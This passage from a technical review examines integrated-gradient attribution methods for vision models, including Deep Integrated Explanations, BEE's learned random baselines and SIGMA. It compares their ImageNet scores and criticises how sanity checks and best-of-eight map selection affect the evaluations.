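The method needs about as much computation as Integrated Gradients because the versions for each layer are added, not multiplied. Three layers with ten steps each need 30 versions, whereas IIA3 needs 1,000. Each version also passes through only part of the network, and how much computation this saves depends on the layer. Barkan and colleagues seem to count ResNet101's resolution stages as layers, since they describe its penultimate layer as a 14-by-14 grid. In that case, the ten versions for the third layer from the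 end each pass through 26 of the network's 33 blocks and account for most of the computation. The total is then near ten full passes, the same as Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

### Results on ResNet101

These are the ImageNet scores for the predicted class. Lower is better for POS, DEL and ADP, and higher is better for the rest.

| Test | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | DIX1 | DIX2 | DIX3 | DIX3, gradients only | IIA3 |
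|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | 45.66 | 56.41 | 55.47 | 56.28 | 57.13 | 56.05 | 56.63 |
| POS | 17.24 | 17.82 | 17.47 | 15.69 | 17.11 | 18.13 | 16.19 |
| INS | 39.87 | 48.14 | 47.53 | 48.09 | 48.91 | 47.88 | 49.12 |
| DEL | 13.49 | 13.97 | 13.72 | 12.84 | 13.36 | 14.52 | 12.74 |
| ADP | 37.52 | 17.87 | 17.21 | 15.68 | 16.02 | 17.43 | 12.84 |
| PIC | 19.94 | 36.69 | 36.54 | 40.21 | 37.29 | 37.10 | 42.91 |
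| SIC | 54.67 | 76.91 | 76.85 | 77.61 | 78.12 | 76.13 | 79.92 |
| AIC | 51.92 | 74.36 | 75.48 | 76.09 | 76.34 | 74.88 | 76.12 |

The gradients-only column tests plain gradients at late layers, a variant missing from the ablation of Iterated Integrated Attributions. Apart from the averaging over layers, this version differs from Integrated Gradients mainly in where the path runs. It achieves between 89% and 99% of DIX3's improvement over Integrated Gradients on NEG, INS, ADP, PIC, SIC and AIC. Most of the gain on these tests therefore comes from moving the path from the pixels to the late layers, and little comes from the activation factor. On POS and DEL, the gradients-only version is worse than Integrated Gradients, and DIX3 is better by only 0.13 on each.

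DIX1 does about as well as Grad-CAM, with each ahead on four tests, because their formulas are similar at ResNet101's last layer. The gradient of the raw class score there is the same everywhere in a channel and along the whole path (see the previous section). Where a channel's minimum is zero, the gradient-only formula therefore gives Grad-CAM's weighted sum of activation maps, and DIX1 gives the same sum with the activations squared. Squaring seems to make little difference at this layer, so DIX3's advantage over its gradient-only version probably comes from the two earlier layers or from the relative weight each layer receives in the average.

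Most of DIX3's lead over Grad-CAM therefore comes from adding layers, except on AIC, where DIX1 already accounts for more than half of it. But DIX2 is better than DIX3 on POS, DEL, ADP and PIC, and worse on the other four metrics. The split is the same on DenseNet201, while on ConvNext-Base DIX3 wins on all eight. A finer grid may explain why DIX2 improves on DIX1's POS and DEL scores, but the third layer's grid should be finer still, and adding that layer makes both scores worse.

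On the three convolutional networks, DIX3 has the best score in all 24 comparisons with ten rival methods. Some of the margins are tiny, such as 0.16 over Ablation-CAM on ADP for ResNet101, and the results have no error bars. The advantage is clearer on transformers. On ViT-Base, DIX3 scores 56.94 on NEG and 14.85 on POS, against 54.61 and 17.32 for GAE. Even DIX1 beats GAE there on every test except SIC.

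### Comparison with the iterated method

The scores of the rival methods are almost identical in the two papers, so DIX3 and IIA3 can reasonably be compared directly. IIA3 is better on six of the eight ResNet101 tests, and DIX3 is better on NEG and AIC. The largest gaps by far are on PIC (42.91 against 37.29) and ADP (12.84 against 16.02), the two tests on which Fake-CAM can get a nearly perfect score. On INS the gap is 0.21. The evidence for IIA3 is stronger on ConvNext-Base, where it leads by about two points on NEG and almost six on ADP. On ViT-Base, DIX3 is slightly ahead on POS, DEL and AIC, and it also scores higher on all four measures for ImageNet-Segmentation.

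An inconsistency between two reported scores affects this comparison. On convolutional networks, DIX1 has the same printed formula as the "last layer only" variant in the ablation of Iterated Integrated Attributions, but Barkan and colleagues report ResNet101 POS scores of 17.47 for DIX1 and 21.76 for the variant. They computed the first score for the predicted class and the second for the target class, but that choice changes no method's POS score by more than 0.41 in their main ResNet101 comparison. The implementations must differ in some way that the formulas don't show.

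The discrepancy matters because the earlier ablation is the main evidence for the second path. IIA2 improves on its own last-layer variant by five points on POS. But it improves on DIX1 by only 0.85 on POS, 0.82 on NEG and almost nothing on AIC when both are scored for the predicted class. Interpolating the image as well still gives a large benefit only on ADP and PIC.

### The sanity tests

Adding layers and multiplying by activations could produce maps that look convincing but depend mostly on the picture. The sanity tests that check for this come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some widely used methods produced nearly the same maps for trained and randomised networks, and they compared these maps with an edge detector's output.

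Barkan and colleagues ran the same tests on DIX3 as on IIA3, again with VGG-19, and got similar results. The rank correlation with the original maps, averaged over 50,000 ImageNet pictures, fell sharply as they randomised more layers, and it was low whichever single layer they randomised. It was also very low for the network trained on shuffled labels, which has memorised its training pictures and performs at chance on new ones.

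Elisha's thesis adds two visual examples. With a trained ResNet50, DIX produced a map focused on a tabby cat, but when the network's weights were random, the map missed the cat. With LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, DIX produced a sensible map of a "1" when the network was trained on the true labels but not when it was trained on random ones.

These results are evidence against the simplest worry, that the maps merely display activations. Randomising only the last layer of VGG-19 leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged, so the drop in correlation must come from the gradients. But a map's visible shape can survive when the correlation falls. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in Integrated Gradients maps after randomising several blocks of a network. The rank correlation dropped to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs of the attributions,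 but stayed clearly positive when they took absolute values. They attributed this to multiplying the input by the gradient, because the input's structure can dominate the product. DIX similarly multiplies by activations, and Barkan and colleagues don't specify whether their correlations use absolute values.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient also pass the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so passing gives DIX no advantage over them. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise gets excellent scores on such tests, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also found that Guided Backpropagation, which scores badly when the weights are randomised, clearly outperformed Integrated Gradients in a test that covered parts of the picture with blurred patches.

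A faithful map should keep some of its shape when only the top layers are random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, the maps still showed features such as a lake surface as irrelevant. The effect can be stronger in networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising a single late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, and the map hardly changed. VGG-19 has no skip connections, but ResNet101 does, so the low correlations on VGG-19 don't show how DIX would behave on ResNet101, or even how it should.

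More recent work gives the tests a limited role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites these shortcomings and uses weight randomisation on VGG-16 as a complementary diagnostic. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes at least one sanity check, plus separate measures of faithfulness and stability. The evaluation of DIX includes sanity checks and faithfulness measures such as insertion and deletion, but no measure of stability, meaning how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly.

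## Random and learned baselines: from Stochastic Integrated Explanations to mixtures of distributions

Iterated Integrated Attributions and Deep Integrated Explanations start every path from a fixed baseline, which is the lowest value in each channel for a convolutional network and a matrix of zeros for a transformer. In *Stochastic Integrated Explanations for Vision Models*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) draw the baseline at random instead. They integrate over the internal values of different layers, repeat the draw to get a varied set of maps, and keep the map that scores best on a chosen test.

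In *Probabilistic Path Integration with Mixture of Baseline Distributions* (2024), Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein compared several baseline distributions and combined them into a mixture. They learned a separate mixture for each combination of network and test. In *BEE* (Baseline Exploration-Exploitation), the group made the mixture depend on the image too. They also adapted random baselines to language models in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* (2024).

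### The five baseline types

BEE computes each map much as DIX1 does, from the last layer alone, but with a random baseline. In a convolutional network, the baseline can be any of these:

- **Constant:** one random value per channel, between the channel's minimum and maximum.
- **Blur:** a blurred copy of the activation maps, with a random blur strength between 0 and 50.
- **Uniform:** an independent random value at every position, between the channel's minimum and maximum.
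- **Normal:** the actual activations plus random noise from a normal distribution.
- **Training data:** the activations of random training pictures. One map of this type is the average of 100 maps, each with a different picture as its baseline.

For transformers, a softmax turns the random baseline matrices into proper attention weights.

The normal type is an odd way to represent missing information because it keeps most of the picture. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) raises this objection to another candidate baseline, the image farthest from the original in pixel values, which also carries a lot of information about the original.

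The printed formula makes the normal type odder still. At ResNet101's last layer, an element with value $u$, baseline $r$ and gradient $g$ has attribution $\tfrac{g}{2}(u^2-r^2)$, as in the section on Iterated Integrated Attributions. Take $g=1$ and an activation of 3. If the baseline is the activation plus noise, noise of $+0.5$ gives an attribution of $-1.625$, and noise of $-0.5$ gives $+1.375$. The average is $-0.125$, the same as for an activation of 0. A normal baseline should therefore produce a map that is flat on average, with random differences between its cells. A constant baseline subtracts the same amount from every cell in a channel, so all constant baselines should rank the cells identically. However, the normal type does very well in the experiments, so the code may differ from the printed formula, as it may for Iterated Integrated Attributions.

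### The trial-and-reward loop

BEE learns which type to draw through repeated trials, with a separate run for each test. Each type has a list of weights that predicts how likely it is to succeed on a given picture. The weights are uncertain, so the method stores a mean and a precision for each one, starting at 0 and 1. One trial goes like this:

1. A context network, which starts as a copy of the classifier's body, turns the picture into a list of numbers $c$.
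2. For each type, the method draws weights $w$ from their current distribution. It picks the type with the highest estimated chance of success, $\sigma(c\cdot w)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. It draws a baseline of that type and computes a map.
4. It runs the test on the map and converts the score to a reward of $+1$ or $-1$. If the scores are continuous, a map that beats 80% of earlier scores gets $+1$ with probability 0.8.
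5. It adjusts the chosen type's mean weights and the context network to make that reward more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the old mean.
6. It raises the precision of the chosen type's weights, so they vary less in later draws.

A type with few trials still has uncertain weights, so it occasionally ranks highest and gets another trial. A type with a good record ranks highest more often. This approach is Thompson sampling. The reward is noisy during pretraining because the earlier scores come from other pictures, so an easy picture can earn $+1$ with a mediocre baseline.

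Barkan and colleagues pretrain on 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set. For each validation image, the pretrained version draws eight baselines, makes a map from each using ten steps, runs the test on all eight maps and keeps the best. A fine-tuned version also updates the weights after each draw, so it has to make the maps one after another.

For the pretrained version, Barkan and Koenigstein repeat their earlier argument that a large enough batch, here of 80 interpolated versions, makes the method as fast as Integrated Gradients. That comparison includes only the passes that build the maps. Scoring eight maps on POS takes another 72 passes through the whole network, because nine masked pictures must be classified for each map. A single training-data map also needs 1,000 interpolated versions.

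### Results and win rates

These are the ResNet101 scores for the predicted class, with IIA3 added from the earlier paper:

| Test | Better | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | IIA2 | IIA3 | BEE, pretrained | BEE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | Higher | 45.66 | 56.41 | 56.29 | 56.63 | 59.10 | 59.38 |
| POS | Lower | 17.24 | 17.82 | 16.62 | 16.19 | 13.69 | 13.47 |
| INS | Higher | 39.87 | 48.14 | 48.01 | 49.12 | 51.15 | 51.73 |
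| DEL | Lower | 13.49 | 13.97 | 13.18 | 12.74 | 11.19 | 10.42 |
| ADP | Lower | 37.52 | 17.87 | 12.79 | 12.84 | 11.35 | 11.09 |
| PIC | Higher | 19.94 | 36.69 | 42.96 | 42.91 | 48.22 | 48.86 |
| SIC | Higher | 54.67 | 76.91 | 78.52 | 79.92 | 81.23 | 81.51 |
| AIC | Higher | 51.92 | 74.36 | 75.49 | 76.12 | 78.45 | 79.21 |

BEE leads on every test, but the row labelled "IIA" in *BEE* repeats the IIA2 figures, and IIA3 is usually the stronger version. Against IIA3, the pretrained version's lead on SIC shrinks from 2.71 points to 1.31. The lead shrinks proportionally more on other networks, from 2.18 to 0.51 on NEG for ViT-Base and from 0.95 to 0.08 on INS for ConvNext-Base. The comparison also leaves out Deep Integrated Explanations and both earlier methods with random baselines, so it can't show whether BEE improves on them.

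The win rates show how often each baseline type produced the best map for a picture, again on ResNet101:

| Test | Normal | Uniform | Blur | Constant | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| POS | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| INS | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| DEL | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| ADP | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
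| PIC | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SIC | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| AIC | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Barkan and colleagues conclude that different tests favour different baselines. The table supports this, but the normal and uniform baselines together win 63% to 89% of the time, depending on the test. Only these two types add independent noise at each position, so their maps probably vary most from draw to draw. A type with more varied maps will produce the best map more often, even if its average map is no better. Variation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rewards learned during pretraining, which depend on single maps, favour the same types on several tests.

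### Choosing the best of eight

For each picture, BEE chooses the best of eight maps with the same test used to score it, while each rival method gets a single map. If the eight scores follow a normal distribution, the best one is on average 1.42 standard deviations better than their mean. BEE would therefore gain from the choice even if all baselines were equally good. On PIC, if each map had a one-in-ten chance of raising the network's confidence by luck, the chance that at least one of eight independent maps would do so is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. BEE's maps share a picture and a network, so they are far from independent and the real benefit must be smaller.

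The paper's appendix includes a useful control that gives Integrated Gradients the same treatment, with learned baselines, fine-tuning and selection of the best of eight maps. The table below compares this control with a single map made at the last layer without random draws. That map matches DIX1's scores on six of the eight tests and almost does on the other two, so it was probably made with DIX1.

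| Test | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, best of 8 | Last layer, one map | BEE, one draw (estimate) | BEE, best of 8 | BEE, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | 45.66 | 51.26 | 55.41 | 55.7 | 59.10 | 61.57 |
| POS | 17.24 | 16.10 | 17.39 | 18.2 | 13.69 | 11.43 |
| INS | 39.87 | 42.13 | 47.53 | 48.5 | 51.15 | 53.12 |
| DEL | 13.49 | 13.01 | 13.72 | 14.9 | 11.19 | 8.47 |
| ADP | 37.52 | 21.43 | 17.21 | 16.7 | 11.35 | 8.42 |
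| PIC | 19.94 | 28.59 | 36.54 | 38.4 | 48.22 | 53.92 |
| SIC | 54.67 | 70.62 | 76.85 | 75.7 | 81.23 | 82.14 |
| AIC | 51.92 | 68.84 | 75.48 | 73.9 | 78.45 | 82.17 |

Random baselines and selection improve Integrated Gradients on every test. They close about 60% of its gap to fine-tuned BEE on ADP, SIC and AIC, but less than 20% on INS and DEL. Guided Integrated Gradients and Blur Integrated Gradients improve similarly. BEE still leads when every method selects from eight maps, so selection doesn't explain all of its advantage over Integrated Gradients. As in the earlier ablations, much of the rest comes from working at the last layer. A single last-layer map beats the best of eight pixel-level maps on six tests.

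The control doesn't separate the effect of better baselines from the effect of more attempts, and the paper reports no results for a single draw. The average score for a single draw can be roughly estimated from the results for 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 draws. If scores are normally distributed, the best draw in sets of these sizes should be 1.03, 1.42, 1.77, 2.07 and 2.34 standard deviations better than the average draw, respectively. The estimates in the table come from fitting a straight line to the pretrained version's five scores against these values and extending it back to zero, which represents an average draw. By these estimates, an average draw scores better than the ordinary last-layer map on four tests and worse on four.

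Nearly all of BEE's lead over that map could therefore come from choosing among attempts. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data and assumes normally distributed scores, which is a poor assumption for PIC because the model's confidence on each image either rises or doesn't. Running BEE with one draw would show how much of the lead comes from choosing among attempts.

Making the mixture depend on the image seems to add little. A version without the context network, which learns one mixture per test, scores 58.43 on NEG, compared with 59.10 for the pretrained version. It is two points worse on ADP but slightly better on PIC and AIC. Barkan and colleagues nevertheless describe it as consistently inferior. They illustrate the value of adapting to the image with a baboon and a basenji that need different baselines on PIC, but they identify one animal as needing the blur in the text and the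 other in the caption.

### One prediction, several maps

Barkan and colleagues answer part of this criticism in advance. Nobody agrees on which test is best, so a user may reasonably choose the map that does best on the test they care about. Choosing this way doesn't require the correct label either, because anyone with the network can run the tests on a new picture using the predicted class. The scores are real, and BEE is a sensible method if the goal is a high score.

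High scores are weaker evidence that a map reflects the network, however, when the method has used the same test to choose the map. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show a related problem by keeping the maps fixed and changing the test's settings. On handwritten digits, the method LRP had the worst of three faithfulness scores when uniform noise replaced the erased pixels, and the best when blurring did. They propose ranking methods across many settings, so that nobody can improve a method's rank by picking a favourable setting.

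The equivalent check for BEE would be to choose a map with one test and score it on the other seven. A map chosen for insertion that also did well on deletion would be much more convincing, but the paper has no such results. Barkan and colleagues do report that the trends stayed the same when they masked pictures with other fillers. They don't specify whether they chose the maps with one filler and scored them with another, which would make this stronger evidence.

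BEE can give up to eight maps for a single prediction. Several maps can be legitimate if they answer different questions. In a picture of two similar dogs, either dog may be enough for the network to predict "dog". A map of what is sufficient could mark just one, while a map of what the network can't do without would have to mark both. Insertion is closer to the first question and deletion to the second. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes separate tests for contrastive questions, such as why the network predicted "sports car" and not "convertible".

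This defence doesn't cover all eight tests. POS and DEL use the same masked pictures, so it is hard to see why they should need different maps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input, and notes that existing measures can rank the same two explanations differently. BEE shows which maps score well on each measure but gives no reason to prefer one measure over another. A user who sees a BEE map therefore needs to know which test was used to select it.

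Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often want one map that does well on several tests. They suggest a combined reward but warn that the tests may conflict. They also list two limitations, the fine-tuned version's slow sequential sampling and the restriction to vision models.

### Other ways to handle the baseline

Most other researchers who use several baselines average the resulting maps instead of choosing one. The Distill study describes Expected Gradients, which assigns pixel $i$

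$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;a\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of baselines, often the training pictures, and $U(0,1)$ makes every point on the path equally likely. A random baseline pixel may happen to match the real pixel and hide its importance, but averaging over hundreds of baselines removes most such accidents. It also preserves completeness, with the average score over the baselines as the reference. Choosing the best of several random maps instead keeps an accident whenever it improves the score.

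In the study's tests, the training-data and uniform baselines did better than most when the highest-ranked pixels were erased. When the researchers instead erased a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise. The researchers name no best baseline, and point out that averaging means choosing a distribution instead of a baseline. BEE requires choosing a test instead of a distribution.

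Masking tests also have a baseline problem, because they need something to replace the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* proves that the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model $F(x) = w\cdot x + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, which is the value Integrated Gradients assigns with a zero baseline, so its ranking is optimal for deletion. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. The paper proposes optimising a replacement image for each network so that the values entering the last layer are all zero. This image removed information more efficiently than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data.

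A different path can also make the baseline matter less. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores on DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion, for 500 ImageNet pictures on a ResNet18. Integrated Gradients scores 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing only the baseline almost doubles its score. The new method, whose path adds coarse structure before fine detail, stays between 0.314 and 0.345. A poor default baseline can therefore make Integrated Gradients look much weaker than it would with a better one, which matters for the comparisons in Barkan and colleagues' papers.

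*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGMA, which does not use a hand-chosen baseline. SIGMA starts from the real picture and changes every pixel slightly in a random direction. It compares the network's confidence in the class after that change and the opposite one, then moves the picture in the direction that lowers confidence. It repeats this until confidence drops below 1%. At each step, it scales the gradients so that they add up to the drop in confidence. The final map is the average over seven such paths.

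On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, SIGMA had a higher SIC score than Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 (0.60 against 0.53) but a slightly lower one on a vision transformer (0.75 against 0.76). On lung scans, SIGMA had the higher SIC score, but its strongest attribution fell inside the region radiologists had marked 58% of the time, against 94% for Integrated Gradients. On X-ray images of baggage, SIGMA did better than Integrated Gradients on all three measures.

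SIGMA satisfies completeness only because of its scaling, which would make almost any map add up correctly. For example, gradients of 0.50 and −0.49 add up to 0.01, so matching a confidence drop of 0.1 means multiplying them by ten, to 5.0 and −4.9. The method's endpoint also still acts as a reference. It is a noisy picture that people can recognise but the network can't, so it shows how the network can lose its prediction, not what the network would do without the information in the picture.
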